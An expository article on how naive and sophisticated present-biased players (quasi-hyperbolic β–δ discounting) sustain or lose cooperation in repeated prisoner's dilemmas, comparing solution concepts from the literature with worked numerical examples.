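# Naive present bias and mispredicted future play in repeated cooperation

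## Present bias, naivety and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Present bias means giving extra weight to the current period relative to all later ones. A person with present bias makes a plan she sincerely prefers, then reverses it when the time comes. Economists have long studied how this affects one person's savings, diet or deadlines, and they distinguish people who foresee their own reversals from people who do not. They know less about what happens when two such people depend on each other. Cooperation between parties who meet repeatedly usually depends on patience, because each keeps her side of the agreement today out of concern for what the other will do tomorrow. What happens to an agreement if its parties wrongly expect to be patient later?

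Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, analysed repeated games between present-biased players who correctly predict their own future behaviour. Flesch, Méder and colleagues (2025), in *Time inconsistency and second-order beliefs over types in extensive-form games*, described a "dearth of literature" on time inconsistency in strategic settings more generally. Studying players who mispredict themselves requires a way to represent what a player wants and what she believes about herself, and a game in which both matter.

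### Extra weight on today

The standard model of patience is exponential discounting, which multiplies a payoff k periods away by δᵏ, where δ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.6, the weights on successive periods are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216. Each is 0.6 times the one before, so a person's ranking of two dated payoffs never changes just because the dates get closer. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that when discounting depends on distance from the present, only a constant rate has this property. With any other pattern, the person will generally depart later from the plan that looks best today.

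Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or β–δ discounting, adds one parameter. If uₜ is the payoff in period t, a player in that period maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

The weights are now 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Setting β = 1 gives exponential discounting, and below 1, a lower β means stronger present bias. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, the weights are 1, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108. Tomorrow gets 0.3 of today's weight, but the day after tomorrow gets 0.6 of tomorrow's, and this difference causes all the problems.

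O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* gives an everyday example of the preference reversal that present bias causes. If people had to choose on 1 February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but most would put the work off if they were given the same choice on 1 April.

The definition reproduces this reversal. As an illustration, take β = 0.5 and, since a fortnight is short, δ = 1. On 1 February both dates lie in the future, so β reduces the seven hours to 3.5 and the eight to 4, and she prefers the seven. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 4, so she waits, although she has learned nothing new about the work since February. Any β below 7/8 produces the same reversal.

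This model developed over about 45 years. Strotz posed the problem and distinguished people who do not recognise their inconsistency from people who bind themselves or plan around it. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, introduced the β–δ weights to describe altruism between generations, with β = 1 representing the "perfect altruism" discussed in *Perfect and total altruism* (2008). In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the same weights to conflict within one person over time. He called them "quasi-hyperbolic" because they mimic the hyperbola-shaped discounting that psychologists had reported in animals and people. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 article compared people who foresee their bias with people who do not, whereas earlier papers had mostly assumed one or the other without defending the choice. O'Donoghue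 and Rabin (2000) then modelled people who partly foresee their bias in *Choice and Procrastination*, a working paper that appeared in print in 2001. The framework is still in use, and *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) extends it to borrowers whose discount factors vary at random and who may overestimate their future patience.

### What a player believes about her future selves

Economists who use this model treat the person at each date as a separate decision-maker. Today's self controls only today's action, and her future selves will do what suits them at the time. So her choice today can depend on what she thinks they will want.

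The perceived future bias β̂ ("beta-hat") is the value of β that a player believes her future selves will have. A sophisticated player predicts her bias correctly, so β̂ = β. A naive player expects no future bias, so β̂ = 1. A partially naive player expects some bias but less than she will have, so β̂ lies between β and 1.

A naive player feels a strong pull towards today but expects to feel none next month. When she looks ahead, β multiplies every future payoff equally, so it cancels out of any comparison between two future dates. She therefore judges April's choices now as a person without present bias would, and she wrongly assumes that she will still judge them that way in April.

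In the April example, the naive worker wrongly predicts in February that she will do the seven hours, while the sophisticated worker correctly predicts that she will put them off. Whether the partially naive worker predicts correctly depends on β̂. With β̂ = 0.9, she expects the eight hours to weigh 7.2 on the day, which is more than seven, so she wrongly predicts that she will work. With β̂ = 0.8, she expects them to weigh 6.4 and correctly predicts that she will not work, even though she is still wrong about her own β. She mispredicts her behaviour only when β̂ and her true β lead to different choices.

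All these workers have the same preferences, and with no way to commit in advance, they all end up working on 15 April. In longer problems, beliefs also change actions. According to Collins in *Sophisticated present bias*, the naive agent plans forwards from today, expecting to keep to the plan, and then replans at every step, while the sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the final period.

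*Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) gives the example of a student who must write a term paper within four periods. The cost of writing it rises each period, from 3 to 5 to 8 to 13, while the reward comes later and is the same whenever she writes. A student without present bias writes in period 1, at a cost of 3. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a present-biased student gives future costs half weight. If she is naive, she compares 3 with half of 5 and waits, sure that she will write in period 2. In period 2 she compares 5 with half of 8 and waits again, and in period 3 she compares 8 with half of 13 and waits until the deadline, when the cost is 13. If she is sophisticated, she works back from the deadline. She sees that she would wait in period 3, so in period 2 she would compare 5 with half of 13 and write. Knowing this, in period 1 she compares 3 with half of 5 and waits, then writes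 in period 2 at a cost of 5.

Self-knowledge helps with the term paper, but it does not always help. Sarver uses the same numbers as rewards. A person can go to the cinema once in four weeks, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order. Without present bias, she would wait for the last film. With it, she values later films at half their worth. If she is naive, she goes in week 3, because 8 is more than half of 13. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and knows that waiting in week 2 would get her only the film worth 8. Half of 8 is less than 5, so she would go in week 2. The same reasoning leads her to go in week 1, to the worst film of the four. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Defecting is more like going to the cinema than writing the term paper, since the gain is immediate and the loss comes later, so players who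 know themselves better will not necessarily cooperate more.

Behaviour does not change smoothly between the two extremes as naivety increases, either. In the term-paper example, a student with β̂ of 0.625 or more acts exactly like the fully naive one, and a student with β̂ below about 0.615 spends 5 units of effort, like the sophisticated one. Between those values, she writes in period 1 and spends only 3. She believes that if she waits, she will skip period 2 and spend 8 in period 3, and even half of 8 is worse than writing now. As Sarver shows, in any finite problem of this kind, a β̂ close enough to β leads to the sophisticated player's behaviour. But for any β̂ above β, however close, there is some problem in which the small error causes a very large loss.

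In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that the player is certain of her β̂, believes her future selves will share it, and never fully learns how present-biased she is. They consider this realistic for procrastinators, who may admit to a general weakness and still underestimate it each time. It is a stronger assumption in a repeated game, because the player can see herself act against her own forecasts round after round.

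Indirect evidence on whether people are naive or sophisticated about their present bias is mixed. People pay for devices that limit their own choices, which only someone who distrusts her future self would want. Strotz, for example, took his university salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, giving up interest he could have used. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive.

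### Impatience, inconsistency and error

Impatience is a low weight on the future, and it need not involve any change of mind. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.3 puts weights of 1, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 on the current period and the next three. The β–δ player with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 also gives the next period a weight of 0.3. The exponential discounter gives less weight to every later period than the β–δ player does, yet she never reverses a plan. Strotz notes in a footnote that a person who keeps abandoning his plans may behave more conservatively than a consistent planner who discounts the future more steeply.

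Time inconsistency is the reversal itself. It comes from β being below 1 and requires no mistake, since a sophisticated player foresees every reversal but cannot prevent it unless she can bind herself. It can also do harm without any mistake. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* reports that agents in credit markets borrow too much and repay too late by the standards of their own long-run selves, whether their beliefs about their future discounting are right or wrong.

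A player's error about their own future behaviour is an error of belief that starts from the gap between β̂ and β. One can vary this error while holding preferences fixed, so comparing a naive player with a sophisticated player who has the same β isolates the effect of naivety. If both abandon an agreement in the same round, naivety did not cause the breakdown, even if the naive player was surprised by it.

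### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The numerical examples from here on use the payoffs below (A's first, then B's). They don't come from any particular paper and keep the arithmetic easy.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

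Whatever B does, A gains 2 by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of −1 if B defects. The same is true for B. In a single round both therefore defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change this if the players are rational and know each other to be rational. They will defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

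*Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the standard result that cooperation can be rational in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if δ is large enough. The usual proof relies on unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger. A player who uses grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever. Her threat is credible because, once the other player is going to defect for ever, she gets 1 a round by defecting and −1 by cooperating. No threat in this game can be harsher, since any player can secure 1 a round by defecting. Grim trigger is also a good test case for present bias because *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* (2025) finds that the bias undermines forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat but has no significant effect on the likelihood that punitive ones sustain cooperation.

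Threats work only on players who give the future enough weight. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) studies when two players can cooperate if neither knows how patient the other is. Naive players, by contrast, are wrong about their own future patience.

In the running example every player has δ = 0.6, and the present-biased ones have β = 0.5. The benchmark is an exponential discounter, with β = 1, whose partner plays grim trigger. If she cooperates throughout she gets 3 in every round, worth

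3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.36 × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5.

If she defects now she gets 5 today and 1 in every later round, worth

5 + 0.6 × 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 6.5.

She cooperates because defecting would gain her 2 today but lose her 2 in each later round, and those later losses are worth 2 × 1.5 = 3 to her now. The gain and the losses are equal at δ = 0.5. With δ = 0.4, the later losses would be worth only about 1.33, and she would defect from impatience alone, without any present bias or mistake about herself.

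The same critical value appears in *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot they know plays grim trigger. There, δ is the probability that the game continues for another round, and a subject should cooperate if and only if δ exceeds 0.5. Because subjects know the robot's strategy, they have little to guess about their opponent and mainly weigh a gain now against a reward later.

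The exponential discounter with δ = 0.6 also has no reason to plan a later defection. Today, she discounts the value of defecting in round ten by the same factor as the value of the cooperation it would replace, so the comparison has the same result as in round one. When round ten arrives, she compares them again with the same weights and reaches the same result.

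## Choosing a solution concept for players with wrong beliefs about themselves

A solution concept is a rule for predicting how people will play a game. The usual one for games that unfold over time is subgame perfect equilibrium. Each player has a strategy, which specifies an action for every situation that could arise, and each strategy must be a best reply to the others from every situation onwards, including situations the players never expect to reach. Grim trigger is a subgame perfect equilibrium for two exponential discounters with δ = 0.6, because cooperating is a best reply while nobody has defected, and carrying out the threat to defect forever is a best reply once somebody has.

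Equilibrium requires each player to do what is best for her given her expectations, and those expectations to be correct. Sophisticated players can meet both requirements because they correctly predict what their later selves will do. For them, the analyst looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium among all the selves of all the players. Sarver notes that one-person problems such as the term paper can have several such equilibria if some self is indifferent between acting and waiting. The convention is to pick the one in which that self acts.

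A naive player meets only the requirement to do what is best given her expectations. The naive student waits in period 1 because she expects to write in period 2, and then she waits again. She is not in equilibrium because the strategy she expects to follow differs from the one she follows. The analyst therefore has to track both the play that a player expects and the play that happens.

### Beliefs that are wrong but not arbitrary

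O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced the perception-perfect strategy in *Doing It Now or Later*. In every period, the player takes the action that is best by her current preferences, given her beliefs about what her future selves will do. Her beliefs can be wrong, but if they could be anything, the concept would predict nothing, so O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Choice and Procrastination* places two conditions on them.

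Internal consistency requires each action in a player's forecast of her own behaviour to be the best one for a self who has bias β̂ and expects the rest of the forecast to come true. External consistency requires her forecast for a given date to stay the same as the date approaches. A student violates it if she believes on Monday that she will write on Thursday, but believes on Tuesday that she will not. With this condition in place, any procrastination in the model comes from misjudged self-control and not from forecasts that change for no reason.

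They assume that she expects her future selves to share her β̂, which they call "complete naivete about her naivete". A partially naive player therefore believes she will be sophisticated from tomorrow onwards. Her forecast is a subgame perfect equilibrium, but the future selves it describes will never exist.

### The perception-perfect outcome

Haan and Hauck (2023), in *Games with possibly naive present-biased players*, extended this idea to games. They changed the vocabulary slightly, which can confuse readers of both papers. O'Donoghue and Rabin use "perception-perfect strategy" for the actions a person actually takes. Haan and Hauck use it for the course of play she expects, and they call what actually happens the "perception-perfect outcome".

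To find the perception-perfect outcome of a game between A and B:

1. Write down what A believes about the future bias of both players. Both can see how biased each of them is today.
2. Suppose that everyone, now and later, shares A's beliefs. Solve the game backwards from the last period, using the biases A expects for all future selves and the true biases for today's. The solution is A's perceived equilibrium.
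3. Do the same for B, starting from B's beliefs.
4. Take A's action for today from A's perceived equilibrium, and B's action from B's.
5. Move to the next period, treat what really happened as the history, and start again.

Without the assumptions in step 2, the analyst would need to know what A thinks B thinks A thinks, and so on without end. Haan and Hauck avoid this by assuming that a player expects her future selves to share her present perceptions ("intraplayer perception naivety") and believes that the other player shares them too ("interplayer perception naivety"). She also expects each player's bias to be the same at every future date.

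Under these assumptions, a naive player never learns about herself, which Haan and Hauck defend as a simplification that fits casual observation. Each player also believes that everyone agrees with her, even when nobody does, so a player who expects to be patient believes that her opponent expects this too. Haan and Hauck once called their concept an equilibrium but dropped the word because the two actions in step 4 need not belong to the same equilibrium.

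Their simplest example has one player with wealth of 1 to spend over three periods. Spending c in a period gives her utility √c, so she benefits from spreading the money out. The example sets δ = 1, so without present bias she spends a third in each period.

Now let her be naive with β = 0.5. In period 1, she expects to divide whatever she leaves equally between periods 2 and 3, as a patient person would. If she spends a₁ now, she therefore expects to spend (1 − a₁)/2 in each later period, and she maximises

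√a₁ + 2β√((1 − a₁)/2).

The best choice is a₁ = 1/(1 + 2β²), or 2/3, and she plans to spend 1/6 in each of the other periods. In period 2 she has 1/3 left, but she again gives the future half weight, so she maximises √a₂ + β√(1/3 − a₂). This leads her to spend a share 1/(1 + β²) of what is left, which is 80%. She spends 4/15 instead of 1/6, and only 1/15 remains for period 3. (The paper prints 1/(1 + 2β²) for her actual spending in period 2 as well. That is an algebra slip, since it would come to 2/3, twice what she has left.)

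A sophisticated player knows that her period-2 self will spend 80% of whatever money is left, so she spends more in period 1. She would rather spend the money now than leave it for her later self to squander.

| β = 0.5 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Naive, planned | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Naive, actual | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
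| Sophisticated, planned and actual | 0.690 | 0.248 | 0.062 |

The naive player's forecast for period 3 is two and a half times too high, but the mistake barely lowers her utility. From these figures, her period-1 self expects a utility of 1.225 and gets 1.204. The sophisticated player does better only in the fourth decimal place, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the bias itself. Mistakes can matter far more when there is another player. Haan and Hauck find, for example, that bargaining breaks down completely when each player foresees the other's bias but not her own.

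### Two earlier concepts that give different answers

Yianis Sarafidis had already proposed two solution concepts while studying a monopolist who sells to naive consumers. The abstract of *Inter-temporal Price Discrimination with Time Inconsistent Consumers* describes one as similar in spirit to subgame perfect equilibrium and the other as relying on backward induction. The two methods give the same answer in ordinary finite games where players see every earlier move, but they can differ when players are naive. *Time Inconsistency and Learning in Bargaining Games* (Akin, 2005) sets out both formally.

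In naive backward induction, a player works back from the end of the game and predicts each move from what she believes about the person who will make it. A naive player assumes the wrong bias for her own future selves and thinks her opponent does the same, so she can mispredict his moves as well as her own.

Sarafidis called his other concept "equilibrium". Akin compares it to a game in which players announce their strategies in advance. Each player takes the other's announcement as given, without asking why he would play that way, and chooses her best reply. The announced strategies must also remain best replies in every subgame, which rules out empty threats. In this equilibrium, players have wrong beliefs only about themselves, not about each other.

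Akin illustrates this with a small game between two naive players, adapted from Sarafidis. In period 1, A can either lock in 7, paid in period 3, or carry on. If she carries on, B chooses Left or Right in period 2, and A then chooses between a smaller payoff at once and a larger one in period 3. After Right, for instance, she can have 7 at once or 8 later. If A takes the smaller payoff, B gets 5 at once for having chosen Right or 6 a period later for having chosen Left. Before period 2, A expects to wait for the larger payoff and B expects to choose Left, but each correctly predicts that the other will give in to temptation. So A carries on, expecting 8. B then chooses Right and A takes the 7, so each player was wrong only about their own behaviour.

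An appendix to Haan and Hauck contains a game in which naive backward induction and the perception-perfect outcome disagree. Both players have β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In period 1, A can end the game, which pays each player 10 at once, or hand the decision to B. In period 2, B can choose a safe option that pays A 24 and B 9 in period 3. Or he can wait until period 3 and then choose between an option that pays A 2 and B 8 at once and one that pays A 5 and B 11 in period 4.

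If the game gets to period 3, B takes the 8, because 11 a period later is worth only 5.5 to him. A naive B does not foresee this. In period 2 he thinks he will wait for the 11, which he values at 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the safe option, so he puts the decision off. A sophisticated B would realise that delay leads to the 8, worth only 4, and would choose the safe option.

Suppose that A is sophisticated about both players while B is naive about himself. Under naive backward induction, A knows that B is naive and that handing him the decision would get her 2 in period 3, so she ends the game and takes 10. In the perception-perfect outcome, A knows that B will be present-biased but assumes that he knows it too. She expects him to choose the safe option, which would give her 24, worth 12 to her now, so she hands over the decision and ends up with 2. Sarafidis's equilibrium gives the same outcome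 as naive backward induction here, since it requires A to be right about what B will do.

In the perception-perfect outcome, A knows exactly how B will weigh his options in period 3 but, strangely, does not consider that B himself might not know. Haan and Hauck acknowledge that their players are "strategically naive" in this way, and that a very sophisticated player might exploit someone else's naivety. Naive backward induction seems to give the more believable prediction when one player understands the other better than the other understands himself.

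The perception-perfect outcome has advantages for studying cooperation. It handles simultaneous moves, which the prisoner's dilemma requires, and it lets players be wrong about each other as well as about themselves. By contrast, Sarafidis's naive players always assume that everyone else is naive, and Akin's players always know the other's type.

### What a naive player thinks others think of her

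A player's second-order beliefs are beliefs about what others believe, for example about that player's bias. Flesch, Sarafidis and colleagues specify these beliefs for each type of player and build a solution concept on them. They find that naive players' second-order beliefs are crucial and lead to different solutions even in relatively simple games. Their examples include bargaining and bank runs.

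A four-period bargaining game from Akin shows how this can happen. Akin solves it in symbols, and the numbers below use β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6. A man without present bias and a naive woman divide a pie of size 1. He makes the offers in periods 0 and 2, and she makes them in periods 1 and 3. If they don't agree by the end of period 3, they get nothing, so in period 3 he would accept anything and she would keep the whole pie.

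Suppose she thinks he also expects her to be patient. A patient person in period 2 would refuse anything below 0.6, since she could have the whole pie one period later. She thinks he knows this, so she expects him to offer 0.6 in period 2 and keep 0.4. In period 1, he would then accept 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.76 for her. In period 0, that 0.76 is worth 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.228 to her, so she will refuse any lower opening offer.

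Now suppose she thinks that he expects her to be impatient. She still believes that she will be patient, so she thinks he is wrong. But she now expects him to offer only 0.3 in period 2, in the hope of keeping 0.7. In period 1 he would therefore hold out for 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, leaving her 0.58. That is worth 0.174 to her in period 0, and she will accept an opening offer of 0.174. (She could also plan to refuse everything until period 3, but from period 0 the whole pie in period 3 is worth only 0.108.)

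Her preferences and β̂ are the same in both cases, but her share is nearly a third larger when she believes that he shares her good opinion of herself. Naive backward induction assumes she believes this and predicts a share of 0.228. Sarafidis's equilibrium predicts 0.174, because she takes his strategy as given and does not consider what he must think of her.

### The common-prior objection

When the woman settles for 0.174, she believes that he wrongly expects her to be impatient. Kwon (2019) points out in *Behavioral Players in a Game* that such beliefs do not fit the usual foundations of game theory.

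Games with private information normally start from a common prior. Everyone begins with the same probabilities for the possible states of the world, and people disagree later only because they have seen different evidence. Let the two possible states be that a certain player is present-biased and that she is not, and suppose that in truth she is. Her rational opponent gives the truth a positive probability. She is naive and gives it zero. Could evidence have brought her there from the same starting point? By Bayes' rule, her probability of being biased after seeing a signal s is proportional to

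P(s if she is biased) × prior probability that she is biased.

The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. If the two players started from the same prior, that prior cannot be zero, because her opponent ended up with a positive probability. She must then have seen a signal that biased people never see, which is impossible because she is biased. So the two players must have started from different priors.

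The players also cannot reach agreement by sharing their opinions. A player who assigns zero probability to the truth about herself will not change her mind when she learns her opponent's opinion, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Her opponent must either agree to disagree or conclude that his own prior was impossible. Kwon thinks this causes little extra trouble in a one-shot game, since the analyst can take the players' beliefs as given. Repeated games are harder because players must interpret unexpected moves. Under standard definitions, the others first revise their view of the mover's type or private information where they can, before they conclude that she has deviated. A player who has ruled out the truth about herself has no obvious way to do this, and neither player can be sure how the other will interpret the move.

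The other approaches mostly avoid the objection. Haan and Hauck use the word "perceptions" rather than "beliefs" to stress that their players do not form them by Bayes' rule. Each player thinks that everyone shares her perceptions, so no player ever notices a disagreement that would need explaining. In naive backward induction, the rational player knows that the naive one is wrong, but she does not know that he disagrees with her. In Sarafidis's equilibrium, the naive player cannot explain her opponent's strategy and simply responds to it.

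An analyst could also make the player uncertain about her own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that their results would change little if she had a range of estimates that was too optimistic on average. If that range included the truth, Bayes' rule would apply again. But she should then learn from her own behaviour, and their analysis depends on her never learning fully.

The difficulty does not arise if no player is wrong about herself. In *Intentional time inconsistency* (2019), a player who shares a common resource may pretend to be present-biased, and the other player assigns some probability to the bias being real. The paper can use the standard concept of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players act optimally and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule where possible.

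Kwon is right that the standard tools don't carry over. The argument shows that naive players cannot have reached their view of themselves by reasoning correctly from a shared starting point, but that is more or less what being naive means, so it isn't evidence that such players don't exist.

### Many perceived equilibria in an infinitely repeated game

Backward induction needs a last period, so it cannot solve an infinitely repeated game. Haan and Hauck consider it fairly straightforward to extend the analysis to an infinite horizon by solving the game as if all future selves had the bias that today's player expects. This works for their bargaining game, which has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) represent a single naive person's choices over an infinite horizon with a system of recursive equations. But the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has two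 players and many equilibria, so a player's beliefs about everyone's bias do not determine what she expects to happen.

In a footnote on procrastination, O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend choosing infinite-horizon strategies that correspond to equilibrium strategies for a long but finite horizon. This rule would be too restrictive for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a known last round, cooperation unravels whatever the players' β and β̂, so permanent defection would be the only perceived equilibrium left.

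An example with two naive players shows how much the choice matters. Both have δ = 0.6 and a mild bias of β = 0.8, and each expects both of them to be patient from tomorrow. (This example and the next follow from the definitions and do not come from a paper.) Defecting against grim trigger brings an immediate gain of 2 and later losses that an exponential discounter would value at 3. A player with β = 0.8 values those losses at 2.4, which is still more than the gain, so she prefers to cooperate. Grim trigger by both players is therefore a perceived equilibrium. Permanent defection is also one, since nobody gains by cooperating alone, and so is a plan in which both defect today and start grim trigger tomorrow.

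The two players need not have the same equilibrium in mind. If A is thinking of grim trigger and B of permanent defection, A cooperates and gets −1, while B defects and gets 5. This outcome satisfies Haan and Hauck's definition, even though the players have identical preferences and beliefs about everyone's bias. Subgame perfect equilibrium would exclude the outcome because it requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the other's actual strategy.

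The analyst must also decide whether a player keeps the same perceived equilibrium throughout the game. Suppose she plans to defect today and start playing grim trigger tomorrow, but tomorrow she defects again. Under her original plan, that second defection ends cooperation forever. She might instead make the same plan again and expect cooperation to begin the next day. Haan and Hauck's definition allows this, since each period's perceived equilibrium only has to take account of the moves so far. O'Donoghue and Rabin's external consistency, applied to a repeated game, would forbid it, because her expectations for round three after a given history could not change between rounds one and two.

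A sensible starting assumption is that both players have grim trigger in mind whenever it is a perceived equilibrium. No threat in this game is harsher than grim trigger, so if these players will not cooperate throughout, players who rely on a milder threat will not either.

### Which concept to use

The right solution concept depends on the situation. Naive players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma move simultaneously, so the perception-perfect outcome is the natural default, as long as the analyst states which perceived equilibrium each player has in mind.

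| Situation | Concept | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Every player foresees her own bias | Subgame perfect equilibrium among the selves | Fails once anyone mispredicts herself |
| One person decides alone and may be naive | Perception-perfect strategy | Leaves out other players |
| Players move simultaneously and do not suspect that others see things differently | Perception-perfect outcome | Nobody can knowingly exploit another player's naivety |
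| Players have no history together, take turns, and may see through each other | Naive backward induction | A naive player may mispredict her opponent too |
| Players know from experience or announcements how the other will play | Sarafidis's equilibrium | A naive player may have no explanation for the other's strategy |
| A naive player may think that others doubt her patience | Explicit second-order beliefs | The analyst has to specify those beliefs |
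| Players are unsure of each other's bias but right about their own | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Excludes naivety |

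## Testing whether mutual cooperation holds

Suppose both players plan to play grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. Each will cooperate today if the gain from defecting is smaller than the later losses, as she weighs them today. Those losses depend on what she thinks will happen later, so an analyst has to make the comparison twice, once with her true β for today's choice and once with her β̂ for the choices she expects from her future selves.

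### The grim-trigger condition

Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment payoff from mutual defection. In the running example these are 5, 3 and 1. A player who cooperates, and expects cooperation to last, gets R today and R in every later round. If she defects, she gets T today and P in every later round. The weights on the later rounds add up to βδ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when

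R + R × βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ T + P × βδ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The right-hand side is the gain from defecting once, divided by the loss in each round of punishment. The left-hand side is the total weight of the future compared with today. *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players* (Bernergård, 2011) uses the same total as one of two measures of patience, and extends folk theorems to players with present bias. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than she could secure alone.

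With δ = 0.6, the left-hand side is 1.5β and the right-hand side is 2/2 = 1, so cooperation requires β ≥ 2/3. A player with β = 0.5 fails the test. An exponential discounter would value the later losses from defecting at 3, but she values them at only 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gains by defecting.

Chade and colleagues express the same comparison as an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), at which an exponential discounter would put the same total weight on the future. The effective factor is exactly 0.5 for β = 2/3, which is the critical value for exponential discounters in this game, and about 0.43 for β = 0.5. Nobody could tell the present-biased player with β = 0.5 from an impatient but consistent one with δ = 0.43 by her choice today, but the two differ in what they may expect of themselves tomorrow.

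When β is below 2/3 in this game, replacing grim trigger with penance or any other strategy cannot rescue cooperation. Unless players randomise in private, permanent defection is the only equilibrium among players who know their own and each other's bias. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff today by 2 whatever the other does, and she can get at least 1 in every later round by defecting. Because the future has a total weight below 1, she will cooperate only if her later payoffs average more than 3 a round, weighting the later rounds by δ. Both players cannot average more than 3, because no outcome gives them more than 6 between them, so they will never cooperate in the same round. Their combined payoff is then at most 4 a round. If one player averaged more than 3, the other would average less than 1 and could do better by defecting throughout.

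### What is known about sophisticated players

Chade and colleagues provide the benchmark case, in which players correctly predict their own future play. Their basic concept is the Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her action in a single round, given that her later selves will follow the strategy. A stronger requirement is that no player would want to rewrite her whole future plan, given her preferences today. The two requirements are equivalent under exponential discounting but not under present bias. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, a player would like her next self to cooperate for the sake of better payoffs later, but knows that self will prefer to defect.

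They prove that players in a repeated game can always avoid this kind of conflict. Any course of play that a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium produces can also come from strategies that meet the stronger requirement. It is enough for the players to answer every deviation with the deviator's worst equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. Deviating then always brings an immediate gain followed by a loss. A player who rejects that trade today, when the gain gets extra weight, won't plan to make it in a later round, when the gain would get no extra weight. A single person facing a fixed problem, such as the student with the term paper, can't avoid the conflict this way because she can't change the consequences of her choices.

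Chade and colleagues also show that in the prisoner's dilemma, raising β or δ never removes an equilibrium payoff if the players can coordinate on a public random signal. This result fails in some other games. In one of their examples, with δ = 0.7, raising β from 11/21 to 12/21 shrinks the set of equilibrium payoffs by ruling out one player's lowest payoffs.

In *Repeated Games with General Discounting*, Obara and Park (2015) allow almost any pattern of discounting in a class of symmetric games that includes competition between firms. They find that in the best symmetric equilibrium the players still take the same action in every period, but that under present bias the harshest punishment may have to cycle between worse and better periods. This complication does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is already the harshest punishment.

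Chade and colleagues mention naive players only in a footnote, which refers readers to Sarafidis's work on games that are not repeated. The three cases below show where the benchmark still applies and where it does not. They are worked out from the definitions rather than taken from a paper. In each case, the two players have the same β and β̂, each believes the other is like her, and δ is 0.6.

### Mild bias: naivety makes no difference

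If β is at least 2/3, both players cooperate, as in the earlier example with β = 0.8, and they predict this correctly however naive they are. Naive and partially naive players overestimate their future β, so the value they believe in also meets the threshold. An observer could not tell from the players' choices and forecasts alone that they were naive.

Players who overestimate their future present bias can fail to start cooperating. Suppose two players have β = 0.7 but wrongly expect it to be 0.6 from tomorrow (β̂ = 0.6). They believe that they will both defect from then on whatever they do now, so neither has any reason to cooperate today. If they had predicted their future β correctly, they would have kept an agreement to cooperate forever.

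### Stronger bias: cooperation is always due to start tomorrow

Now let β be 0.5. If both players planned to cooperate from today onwards, each would value following the plan at 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 but defecting at 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 5.75, so the agreement fails today.

A naive player thinks that it will hold from tomorrow. Her future selves, as she imagines them, have β = 1 and will find the later losses worth 3 against a gain of 2. She can therefore believe in the following plan: both players defect today and start grim trigger tomorrow. Given that the other defects today, cooperating would only turn her payoff of 1 into −1. And given her beliefs about tomorrow, everyone will want to cooperate then. The plan is a perceived equilibrium, and she values it at

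1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25.

When tomorrow comes, she has β = 0.5 again. She compares 5.25 with 5.75, defects, and can make the same plan for the following day. The other player does the same. They get 1 in every round, which was worth only

1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75

from the first day's point of view. She expected 3 a round from tomorrow and gets 1.

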